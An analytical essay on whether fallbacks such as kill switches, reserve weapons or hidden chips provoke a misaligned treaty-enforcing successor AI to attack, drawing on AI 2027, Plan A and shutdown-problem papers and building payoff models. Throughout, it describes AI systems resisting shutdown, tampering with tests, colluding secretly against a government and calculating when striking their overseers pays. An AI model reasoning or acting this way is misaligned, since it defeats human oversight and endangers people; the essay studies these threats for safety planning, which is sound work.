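# Whether Fallbacks Against a Misaligned Successor AI Provoke It to Strike First

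## Joint successor AI systems and the fallbacks kept against them

A jointly designed successor is an AI system that rival parties, such as the United States and China, would build together and put in charge of enforcing a settlement between them. To do this, it would need weapons, or control of the computing and industry that weapons depend on. No such system exists. The idea comes from essays, forum discussions and scenarios about how very capable AI might change the rivalry between states. If the successor turned out to be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with the ones its designers intended, the designers would have given those weapons or that control to an opponent.

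A cautious party would therefore want a fallback, which is any way to stop, replace or survive the successor if it turns out misaligned. Every fallback relies on a reserve, which is some physical or computational capacity such as a shutdown device, a stored copy of an older AI or a few missiles. A reserve that threatens a misaligned AI might make the AI more cautious, but the reserve is also a target, so keeping it might instead lead the AI to attack early.

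### Why rivals might build one AI together

Two states that each spend heavily on their armed forces would both be richer if both stopped. But a state that disarms alone is vulnerable to its neighbor. It has little reason to trust the neighbor's promise not to exploit that weakness, because nothing would hold the neighbor to the promise once the state had disarmed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is one of their standard explanations for war.

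Within a country, courts solve the problem by punishing people who break contracts. Groups of states have occasionally created an enforcer with power over themselves. The American states gave control of hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation. The great powers have never done this globally because there is no institution that all of them would trust with enough force to bind them.

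An AI might earn that trust where a human institution could not, if its designers could fix the rules it follows and show each other that they had done so. It would also last a long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the general claim that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly whatever a human mind can) will make it technologically feasible for institutions to last millions or even trillions of years. Durability makes the enforcer's commitments credible, but it also means that a mistake in the design may be permanent.

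The argument assumes that the rivals can save something by not fighting. In a constant-sum conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss and fighting destroys nothing that both value, no settlement is better than war for both sides. Few real rivalries are constant-sum. Suppose side A would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.56 of the prize to A and 0.24 to B. A lottery with the same odds and no war is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, so both should prefer it even if their goals are completely incompatible.

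The idea of making the enforcer a new AI predates any AI capable of the role. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. Companies can trade, and pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, or they can merge, and bear agency costs (losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own interests) for as long as the merged firm lasts. AIs might lose far less by merging. They would build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is), wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, with an agreed weight w, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Each parent would have to check the new AI only during its construction. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AIs might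 voluntarily merge into one.

Building a successor under each other's watch could also help when one side has a secret it can't safely reveal. Say that A has a hidden military advantage and wants a larger share for it, but would lose the advantage by showing it to B. With A watching, B could build a successor that A can see is committed to giving A a larger share if an agreed check confirms the claim. The drawbacks are that A reveals something by admitting that the advantage exists, and B has to open its own designs to inspection.

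In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), an American AI called Safer-4 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 negotiate in July 2028 without trusting each other at all. They agree to design a new AI together, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce their treaty. This duty overrides any later order or attempt at retraining. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The two countries replace their old chips at a matched pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Nobody has to track down every old chip, because once a supermajority of chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as a forecast and say that they do not endorse many of the actions in it.

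The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has since drawn up a slower route called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to both scenarios, describes a US–China deal that should hold even if each side tries its hardest to cheat, because nearly all AI chips sit in data centers that both sides audit. Governments hand over what the planners call the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons, to AIs only around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Human leaders continue to make day-to-day policy. Actual diplomacy is far from either scenario. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control over AI at their September 2026 dialogue, but told its readers not to expect a treaty.

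### How a jointly built AI could still be misaligned

Building a successor AI jointly protects each party against the other, since each will search the design for anything that favors its rival. It gives less protection against the AI itself. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, inside a modern AI, and nobody writes its goals in by hand. The parties could hold the weights jointly, examine them for months, and still not know how the AI will behave in a new situation. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly write that a company can train an AI on a document of principles but cannot check whether the training worked, beyond observing that the AI seems to comply so far.

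The engineers or AIs that train the successor could also sabotage it by planting a goal that it acts on only after the handover, and tests will catch this only if nobody has tampered with them. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that China's AI, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and they offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, which find no problem. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2, which is in fact misaligned, has been running security across China's data centers, implying that it could have tampered with the tests. Any real verification scheme would face the same regress, because somebody has to verify the tools it uses.

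Mutual suspicion doesn't protect against an error that both sides share. If they rely on the same training method, and it has a flaw that neither understands, each will inspect the result, find no trace of cheating, and approve it. The human team responsible for Safer-4 has a similar worry. AIs wrote most of the tests and the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe), and the team fears an earlier mistake that it would discover too late to act on.

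For China's leaders, Consensus-1 is misaligned from its first day, even though it has no technical fault and does what its two AI designers intended. Behind the public treaty, the designers have struck a private deal, which Safer-4 reports to the White House and DeepCent-2 conceals from Beijing. Around 2030, the AIs help to topple the Chinese government.

Parties might still agree to a joint successor, since it only has to be better than the alternative. A leader who expects the rival to outgun him within months may well accept some risk that the successor is misaligned, which is the risk a fallback is meant to address.

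### What a party might keep in reserve

The simplest fallback is a shutdown mechanism, which cuts the successor's power or disables the chips it runs on. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of Plan A's four principles is that progress must be reversible, so if the deal breaks down, each side uses kill switches on the other's hardware to destroy the computing power built since the deal began. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The planners have a cheating government in mind, but the same switches would also stop an AI running on those chips, unless it had disabled them first. Researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), which also reported that AI companies are already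 building emergency brakes.

A party might also store copies of earlier AIs that it trusts more than the successor, along with hardware to run them. In an emergency, these AIs could take over the successor's duties or help people fight it. The chips in *AI 2027* would largely rule out this option, because the old models could run only on machines that had not been replaced.

The most traditional fallback is to keep nuclear or conventional weapons outside the successor's control. Under Plan A, governments keep their nuclear weapons until about 2040, when an aligned AI takes control of the missiles and can refuse a mad order to launch. Anyone who wanted an armed fallback after that would have to withhold some weapons from the handover.

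The last type of fallback is isolated infrastructure, meaning data centers, power plants and factories that have no connection to the networks the successor controls, and that people could use to survive it and rebuild. Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if a government hid the other 1.5%, a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. Plan A treats hidden chips as a form of cheating, but someone who distrusts the successor could see them as a fallback.

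Whoever keeps a reserve also decides how much to tell the successor about it. If the reserve is declared, the successor knows that it exists and what its details are. If it is hidden, even its existence is secret. If it is partly disclosed, the successor knows that it exists but not where it is or how many sites it has.

### Why almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being stopped

An AI can resist shutdown without fearing death or disliking people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the usual argument that an AI cannot achieve most goals if it is switched off, so staying on is useful for a wide range of them. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Researchers call a subgoal that serves many different final goals a convergent instrumental goal. The paper also describes a stranger case, in which people want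 the AI to shut down but its training has taught it to value steps toward shutdown for their own sake. The AI may then stay on indefinitely, collecting credit for those steps.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument as theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes through a small example. An agent in a virtual environment can go right, go left or shut down. Under most reward functions, right ranks at least as high as left, and left at least as high as shutdown. This holds for any discount factor γ, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Shutdown ranks last because it leads only back to itself, which leaves the agent no other options. If rewards are assigned at random to four places where a patient agent could settle for good, one of them shutdown, then shutdown will be the best of the four only a quarter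 of the time.

What counts as "most" goals depends on how one assigns probability to possible goals, and the philosopher Gallow has criticized the argument on this ground. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assigning such probabilities. If a goal requires the agent to operate for some length of time, then shutting it down sooner necessarily reduces how far it attains the goal. Assuming the agent counts that shortfall as a loss, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, though this shows little about how strong the reason is. The argument fits the present case well, because a successor whose task is to enforce a treaty forever has a goal that clearly requires continued operation.

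An agent that wants to avoid shutdown won't necessarily attack the people who could order it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that this motive leads to catastrophe only if the agent regards the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown. It might hide, bargain or behave well instead. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that for almost all reward functions, a misaligned agent has a positive incentive to seize control sooner or later. The paper's theorem, however, is conditional. Given a probability p that humans shut the agent down and a finite loss C from confronting them, the incentive is positive only if the agent's discount factor exceeds a threshold γ* that depends on p and C, so an agent that cares little about the distant future may leave humans alone.

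Some agents would even want to comply with a request to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats the request as information, since humans may have noticed a coming catastrophe that the agent missed. An agent that draws this inference will expect worse results from staying on, and from tampering with the shutdown button, than from stopping. This is reassuring if the agent's idea of a catastrophe resembles ours, but a misaligned successor would probably learn from the request only that humans had discovered its misalignment.

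Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that the claim that power is a convergent goal contains some truth but may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its final goals. He found the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A system that holds the weapons of two rival blocs would nearly fit that description.

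### Preemptive and preventive first strikes

A human reserve lowers what a misaligned successor AI can gain by attacking, since people who survive the attack could still switch it off or destroy what it wanted. But the reserve also makes peace less safe for the AI, because the people who hold it may someday use it, and this gives the AI a reason to attack the reserve.

Much then depends on survivability (σ), the probability that the reserve still works after a first strike, an attack meant to destroy it before anyone can use it. When σ is 0.9, a first strike fails nine times in ten and leaves the attacker facing alerted enemies with a working weapon, but when σ is 0.1, it removes the threat nine times in ten. Strategists use the term first-strike stability for a crisis in which neither side sees an advantage in attacking first. The opposite worry is provocation, in which a reserve prompts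 an attack by an AI that would otherwise have waited or coexisted with humans.

An attacker can have two motives for striking first. It strikes preemptively when it expects the other side to attack very soon. A successor might do this if it learned that officials would order its shutdown that night. It strikes preventively when no attack is near but waiting would worsen its position, for instance because a second shutdown site is under construction or next year's audit is likely to expose its real goals.

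A fallback mostly risks provoking a preventive attack. A dormant reserve poses no immediate threat, so the successor's reason to destroy it is the long-term danger. Preemption becomes a motive later, if people start to suspect the successor and it notices their preparations. The preventive motive reverses if the successor grows stronger every year while the reserve ages. Waiting then improves the successor's position, and a patient successor would hold off until σ had fallen far enough to make the attack easy.

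## Decision models of when a fallback deters an AI and when it invites attack

Mathematical models can compare what a misaligned successor gains by waiting with what it gains by attacking. They use invented numbers, so they can't predict what a real AI would do, but they show which properties of a fallback deter an attack and which provoke one.

### One AI facing a fixed chance of shutdown

The most direct model is in Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. Time passes in steps. The AI earns a reward r on each step that it runs, and humans shut it down permanently with probability p per step. Its discount factor is γ. An AI that never attacks can therefore expect a total of

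r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The AI can instead attack, at a one-time cost C. The attack takes up one step, during which the AI earns nothing, and it always succeeds. From then on the AI collects r on every step and nobody can shut it down, so attacking is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With r set to 1, attacking beats never attacking if C is below the threshold

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99, being free of human control is worth 99 units, where a unit is one step's reward. Saklakov calculates that if p is 1%, staying under human control is worth 50.25 units, so C* is 48.75 and the AI attacks if doing so would lose it less than about 49 units. If p is 5%, the same formula gives a value of only 16.8 units for staying under control, and C* rises to about 82.2.

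Now suppose that an attack would bring this AI losses of 60 units. It does not attack while p is 1%. If the humans then add a reserve that raises p to 5% and changes nothing else, it attacks. To deter this AI, the reserve must also raise the losses from attacking above 82.2 units, for instance by surviving the attack and destroying things that the AI values.

When p is zero, C* is −1, so even an attack with zero cost isn't worth the step it takes, because the threat of shutdown is the only motive for attacking in the model. A real misaligned AI might also want the land, energy or computing power that people use, which would give it a reason to attack even people who had no fallback. When p is 100%, C* is 98, so an attack with a higher cost than that would never be worthwhile for the model's AI, however likely shutdown was.

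Less patient AIs have less reason to attack. If attacking is free, the AI attacks only when γ exceeds (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 when p is 1% and 0.82 when p is 5%. An AI with γ = 0.5 would not attack even for free when p is 50%. Attacking leaves the AI worse off in four of the six cases Saklakov tabulates, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that almost every misaligned AI has a positive incentive to take control.

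Saklakov makes two suggestions that bear on fallbacks. States could monitor off switches jointly, so that everyone trusts that p will stay low and an otherwise aligned AI has nothing to fear. They could also build controls so extensive that the AI expects an attack to fail or to cost too much. (The paper's two-player version, in which humans may attack first, belongs with the bargaining models of mutual fear.)

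### What changes when attacks can fail and AIs can grow stronger

Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, which removes most of what a reserve is for. The assumption is easy to relax, although Saklakov does not do so. If an attack succeeds with probability a and a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, attacking is worth 99a − C to the AI with γ = 0.99. If C is zero and p is 1%, the AI needs more than a 51% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If p is 5%, a 17% chance is enough. Lowering the chance of success therefore strongly deters an AI that feels fairly safe, but only weakly deters one that expects humans to stop it soon.

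The model also fixes p in advance, although the AI's behavior could change it. People would be far more likely to use a reserve against a successor they had caught lying than against one with a clean record. If good behavior keeps p close to zero, behaving well may be a misaligned AI's easiest way to protect itself. But if it learns that p is about to rise, because auditors have found something odd in its logs, it has the full preventive motive to attack. The AI with an attack cost of 60 would tolerate a permanent risk of 1% per step but would attack if it learned that the risk was about to rise to 5%.

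The third assumption is that waiting never makes the AI stronger. In Saklakov's model, the AI attacks immediately or not at all, because it would lose just as much by attacking later and gain less. Saklakov concedes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the AI became more capable over time, as most people would expect of a successor in charge of weapons and industry.

Suppose that an attack would reduce the AI's payoff by 40 units today but by only 5 in ten steps' time. Attacking now is worth 59 to the AI. When p is 1%, waiting ten steps and then attacking is worth about 86, so the AI waits. When p is 10%, the same plan is worth only about 36, because humans will probably have shut the AI down before then, so the AI attacks now. In this example, a low chance of shutdown delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. The delay is useful if people use it to discover that the successor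 is misaligned, but much less useful if they let the reserve decay in the meantime.

### AIs that would leave the off switch alone

In Saklakov's model, humans shut the AI down at random. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an AI that treats a shutdown as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

Their game has a human and a robot. The robot has a plan but is unsure of the plan's value to the human, U. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

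Say the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the plan when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 7. The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the robot never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

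They also show why the result no longer holds when the human acts at random. If a coin flip decided whether the plan went ahead, waiting would be worth only 2 in the example, and the robot would do better to act. With a fixed chance of shutdown, waiting is never worth more than the better of the other two options. Saklakov's fixed p has the same effect, since his AI learns nothing from being shut down.

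Real people fall between the rational human and the coin. If the human in the example makes the wrong decision more than 30% of the time, the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because only the car knows what it is supposed to do. A robot that is completely certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never makes mistakes.

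Designers therefore have to balance two risks described in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot that is too certain and thinks the human irrational has less reason to allow shutdown, while one that is too uncertain asks permission so often that it is useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates preferences and a robot that uses a machine learning model to estimate how strong those preferences are. When the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. A robot whose model does not account for uncertainty might disable the switch.

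These results are useful to anyone designing a successor, and they suggest that a fallback need not provoke a well-designed one. They are much less reassuring about a successor whose design has failed, because every proof assumes that the AI wants what is best for the human. If its goals were directly opposed to the human's, the human would block the plans it liked and approve the ones it disliked, so waiting for permission would be the worst thing it could do. A design could also fail more subtly, producing an AI that tries to serve people but is very sure of a distorted picture of what they want. If people tried to switch it off, it would attribute their decision to poor judgment, much as the car does with the toddler.

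### Doubts about whether a misaligned AI would attack

The claim that most misaligned AIs would resist shutdown rests on the argument from convergent instrumental goals. Several philosophers think this argument supports much less than people have concluded from it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Money would help most people get what they want, and most people pursue it, but few rob banks, because most also care about other people and the law.

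Thorstad raises three problems for the theorem by Turner and colleagues that Saklakov relies on. One is that resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an AI already trying to take over, but doesn't show that the AI would try.

His second problem comes from a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state, which ranks last because it leads nowhere else, with "Dreamland". This is a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the AI can move around in but never leave. The theorem's way of counting implies that most AIs would choose to enter Dreamland, so engineers could neutralize a dangerous AI by telling it about the place. If a clever AI would instead see that these states are all much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

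The last problem is that the theorem describes what happens when one shuffles an agent's rewards among the possible states. A particular agent that values shutdown more than anything else available to it will shut down, even if most reshufflings of its rewards would produce an agent that refuses.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent others from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering, not about the act itself. That may be reasonable for disconnecting a wire, but destroying a guarded missile site takes substantial resources and may fail, so the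 theorem does not apply directly to a first strike.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes almost nothing about what the AI wants. He draws its desires at random, assigning a number to how much it likes each way the world could turn out, and allows that it may also care about how it gets there. When such an AI has two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. Biases appear only with three or more options or with a series of choices, and they can be small. In one illustration with three options, the AI chooses the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable one 29%.

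Gallow finds three such biases: toward acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later, and preserving one's current desires. None is a bias toward survival itself. If repeated rounds of Russian roulette offer more future choices than a safe option that ends the game, an AI with random desires will probably play.

Two of these biases bear on the design of fallbacks. Gallow points out that a plan to exterminate humanity could depend sensitively on how people respond, and so leave more to chance than the alternatives. A reserve that might survive adds to that uncertainty, which should count slightly against an attack. The bias toward preserving desires has the opposite effect, because an AI may resist a shutdown meant to change what it wants. If that is right, a fallback that pauses the successor for inspection should provoke it less than one that retrains it. Southan, Ward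 and Semler dispute even this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing good means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that existing accounts of promoting a goal cannot support the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

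A milder doubt, and the most relevant one for fallbacks, is that an AI might want power but not enough to destroy humanity for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states likewise seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. A badly designed fallback could provoke such an AI to attack when it would otherwise have coexisted with humanity.

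Tarsney, replying to Gallow and Thorstad, models an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. He claims that near-absolute power would tempt most agents, except those whose prospects are already very good without seeking power and those that would have to give up a great deal to seek it. He also distinguishes agents that are easy to please, because they find most outcomes nearly ideal, from agents that are hard to please and care about reaching a few rare outcomes. A hard-to-please successor might gamble on a war that an easily pleased one would have little reason to risk.

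A reserve affects both exceptions, since it makes seizing power less attractive, and peace too. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be for an agent that has a limited chance of success and a lot to lose if it fails. He leaves this to future research, noting that it would need well-motivated assumptions about the agent's goals. The objections above are reasons to think a misaligned successor is less likely to attack, but it still isn't safe to plan for only one kind of AI. A jointly designed successor won't have random desires, and nobody knows how far the desires produced by a failed design would be from the intended ones. A useful model has to cover both an AI that wants everything and one that would be satisfied with less.

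### A simple model of a vulnerable reserve

The model below is an illustration, not a published result. It leaves out time and focuses on survivability, which Saklakov's model omits.

Begin with a misaligned AI that wants complete control and will eventually get it unless humans stop it. Complete control is worth 1 to the AI, and defeat is worth 0. The humans have a reserve with three properties:

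- q is the probability that they use it if the AI waits.
- s is the probability that it defeats the AI if they use it while it is in working order.
- σ is its survivability against a first strike.

A strike can also fail, with probability f, for reasons unrelated to the reserve, such as a mistake by the AI or a lucky guess by its operators. If a strike destroys neither the reserve nor the humans' ability to use it, the humans are certain to use it.

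An AI that waits loses only if humans use the reserve and it works, so waiting pays 1 − qs. An AI that strikes has to avoid both kinds of failure, so striking pays (1 − f)(1 − σs). Rearranging the two shows that the AI strikes if

s[q − (1 − f)σ] > f.

The table gives the AI's payoffs when f is 0.1 and q is 0.5.

| Reserve | σ | s | Waiting pays | Striking pays | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
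| None | – | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Strong but vulnerable | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.792 | Strike |
| Strong and survivable | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.522 | Wait |
| Weak and vulnerable | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.864 | Wait |

A strong reserve provokes this AI to strike if the reserve is easy to destroy, but deters it once σ exceeds about 0.37. A weak reserve is safe because it threatens the AI too little to be worth attacking. When σ is 0.2, the AI prefers to strike once s passes 0.31, so making a vulnerable reserve more powerful without also protecting it can provoke an attack.

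The result depends on how q compares with σ. If the reserve is more likely to survive a strike than humans are to use it in peacetime, striking only worsens the AI's position, so it won't strike, whatever the value of s. A reserve that people would use on weak evidence therefore needs more protection than one they would use only on strong evidence. If both σ and f are zero, the AI strikes against any reserve with any chance of being used successfully. This resembles Saklakov's model with a free attack and a very patient AI.

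A fallback that deters the AI at the handover may invite attack years later, even if the reserve doesn't change. In the last row, the AI tolerates the weak reserve because a strike has a 10% risk of failing for other reasons (f = 0.1). If the AI grows more capable and f drops below 0.0625, striking becomes the better choice.

### Why a provoking reserve can still be better than none

Against this AI, the strong but vulnerable reserve in the table is better than no reserve, even though it causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Without a reserve, the AI waits and obtains complete control, which is worth 1. With the reserve, it strikes and wins with a probability of only 0.792.

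The same holds for any reserve in the model. If s increases while q, σ and f stay fixed, neither the AI's payoff from waiting, 1 − qs, nor its payoff from striking, (1 − f)(1 − σs), rises. The AI chooses the larger of the two, so a stronger reserve never improves its best result. In a constant-sum conflict, whatever the AI fails to gain goes to the humans, so having the reserve never leaves them worse off, even if it provokes an attack.

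Even a reserve that could not survive any strike has some value here. With σ at 0 and s at 0.6, the AI strikes and destroys the reserve every time, but it has to accept a 10% risk that its strike fails for some other reason. It could have avoided that risk if the humans had been helpless.

People who object that a fallback might provoke a misaligned AI are therefore making a further assumption about the AI or the humans. If the AI was always going to take everything, provoking it early only makes the humans lose sooner what they would have lost anyway.

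### When a reserve leaves humans worse off

The objection is strongest when the AI would otherwise have coexisted with humans. Suppose living alongside humans is worth 0.92 to the AI, perhaps because it likes having people around or because the share of resources they would keep is small compared with its own. If humans have no reserve, a strike is worth 0.9, because f is still 0.1. That is less than 0.92, so this misaligned AI would leave undefended humans in peace.

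Now the humans add a reserve with s = 0.6, and there is a 0.1 chance that they will use it even if the AI stays peaceful, because of a false alarm, a change of government or a technical fault. The value of coexistence falls to 0.92 × (1 − 0.06), or about 0.865. If σ is 0.05, striking is worth 0.873, so the AI attacks, though it would have stayed peaceful without the reserve. If σ is 0.2, striking is worth 0.792, and the AI does not attack.

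The humans could avoid provoking this AI either by raising σ above about 0.065 or by lowering the chance of using the reserve against a peaceful AI to below about 3.6%. Below 3.6%, coexistence is still worth more than 0.9 to the AI, so it has no reason to strike even if σ is zero. The 3.6% figure is somewhat optimistic because the calculation assumes that a failed attempt to use the reserve would leave the peace intact, but an AI that survived an attempt to kill it might become less willing to coexist.

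A reserve can lower the AI's chance of victory and still leave humans worse off, because war can also destroy things that both sides value, or that the humans would have kept under the AI's rule. An AI that takes over quietly might let most people live, while a war over a few missile sites could kill billions even if the humans won. Suppose people value a quiet takeover at 0.2, victory after a war at 0.5 and defeat in a war at 0. Without a reserve, they get 0.2. The strong but vulnerable reserve from the table gives them a 0.208 chance of winning the war, which is worth only 0.104.

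An AI's mistakes about the reserve matter for a similar reason. The AI acts on its own estimate of σ, which secrecy can distort. The AI that preferred coexistence will attack if it believes σ is 0.05 when the true value is 0.2, even though peace would have been better for both it and the humans. Such a mistake can hurt the humans only when peace is better for both sides. In a constant-sum conflict, it would help them, since they gain whatever the AI loses by choosing badly.

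Human carelessness can make a reserve harmful even in a constant-sum conflict. The earlier proof held everything except s fixed, but people with a fallback may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose that, without a fallback, two governments would hand over power only once the chance of misalignment had fallen to 5%. With the vulnerable reserve, they feel safer, cut testing short and accept a 20% chance. The reserve reduces a misaligned AI's chance of victory from 1 to 0.792, but the overall chance of losing to a misaligned AI rises from 5% to about 16%.

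Whether to keep a reserve then depends partly on which kind of misaligned AI is more likely. Suppose that people value coexistence at 0.9, stopping the AI at 0.5 and defeat at 0, and don't know whether a misaligned successor would want complete control or settle for coexistence. A reserve with s = 0.6 and σ = 0.05 provokes both kinds. It gives people a 12.7% chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise have taken complete control, but it loses them coexistence with an AI that would have settled for it. Keeping this reserve is better than having none only if fewer than about 7% of misaligned successors would have coexisted.

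Raising σ to 0.2 changes that answer considerably. The reserve still provokes an AI that wants everything, but people now have a 20.8% chance of stopping it. The AI that would have coexisted stays peaceful, so the only loss there is the 6% chance that people shut it down needlessly. The reserve is now worth having unless more than about 81% of misaligned successors would have coexisted. The answer changes this much because, past a fairly low level of survivability, the reserve stops provoking the AI that people had the most to lose by fighting. That reason doesn't depend on the invented values, though the percentages do.

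## Bargaining models of mutual fear between humans and AI

The models above treat the chance that humans use their fallback as fixed. In a real crisis, officials would be more likely to use the fallback if they expected the successor to attack, and a successor that knew this would have more reason to attack. The two sides could therefore go to war even if both preferred peace.

### How fear of attack can cause an attack

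The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem for the RAND Corporation with nuclear powers in mind. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he examined whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect between two rational players who understood their situation, as each came to fear what the other feared.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 10 to humans and 10 to an AI. A surprise attack is worth 8 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 4. Neither side would attack an opponent it knew to be peaceful. But if humans think the AI will attack with probability x, waiting is worth 10 − 10x to them and attacking is worth 8 − 4x, so attacking is better for them when x exceeds one third.

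Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the AI wants war for its own sake, which isn't enough to make them attack. But they also think there is a 30% chance that an AI that wants peace would strike first because it wrongly believes they are about to shut it down. This raises the total chance that the AI will attack to 37%, which is enough to make the officials attack. An AI that can follow their reasoning will predict this, so its belief that they are about to shut it down will be correct.

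A survivable reserve gives both sides less reason to strike first out of fear. If it raises what humans get after a surprise attack from 0 to 3, they can hold off striking until the chance of an AI attack reaches two thirds. If it also lowers the value of a surprise attack to the AI from 8 to 5, the AI can hold off until it puts the chance of a human attack at about 56%. Officials whose reserve would not survive a first strike have to decide much faster. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning comes.

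Adding to a reserve can make peace safer. Schelling noted in *The strategy of conflict* that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual disarmament view about limiting missiles. If an attack would destroy a shutdown site four times in five, a reserve of one site has a chance of survival, σ, of 0.2. With five sites, the chance that at least one survives is 0.67 if the attacks succeed or fail independently. An AI that has found one site may well know how to find the others, which would make the real figure lower.

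### Peace with an AI that loses nothing by attacking

Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* presents a two-player game in which humans either trust the AI or shut it down preemptively, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The paper describes most of the payoffs only in words.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | High for both | Very low for humans; the AI gets the value of a takeover |
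| Humans preempt | Moderate for humans; 0 for the AI | Low for both |

Let Δ be how much more the AI gains by fighting humans who trust it than by cooperating with them. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Saklakov claims that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists when Δ is zero or more, because humans will expect betrayal and act first.

The claim holds when Δ is positive, because the AI would abandon any peace based on trust. When Δ is zero, the claim fails under the standard definition of equilibrium. The AI gains nothing by starting a fight, and humans lose by shutting down an AI that cooperates, so trust and cooperation are an equilibrium. Saklakov concludes the opposite by assuming that an indifferent AI might fight anyway.

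Whether humans should preempt an AI that might fight depends on how bad a takeover would be. If the payoffs to humans are 10 for peace, 5 for shutting down a cooperative AI, 2 for open conflict and 0 for a takeover, they should preempt only if they think the AI is more than 71% likely to fight. If a takeover is worth −100 instead, the threshold falls to about 5%. A takeover might kill everyone, so governments would probably use a threshold closer to 5%. Saklakov's conclusion may therefore be right in practice, although his proof doesn't establish it.

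Peace is possible even when Δ is positive. Saklakov doesn't say whether open conflict is worth more to the AI than the 0 it gets from submitting to shutdown, and a strong fallback could make conflict worth less than that. An AI that expected a shutdown would then submit, humans who expected it to submit would prefer to trust it, and an AI that expected trust would attack. No pair of fixed choices would be stable, so both sides would have to act unpredictably, and they would sometimes end up at peace by chance.

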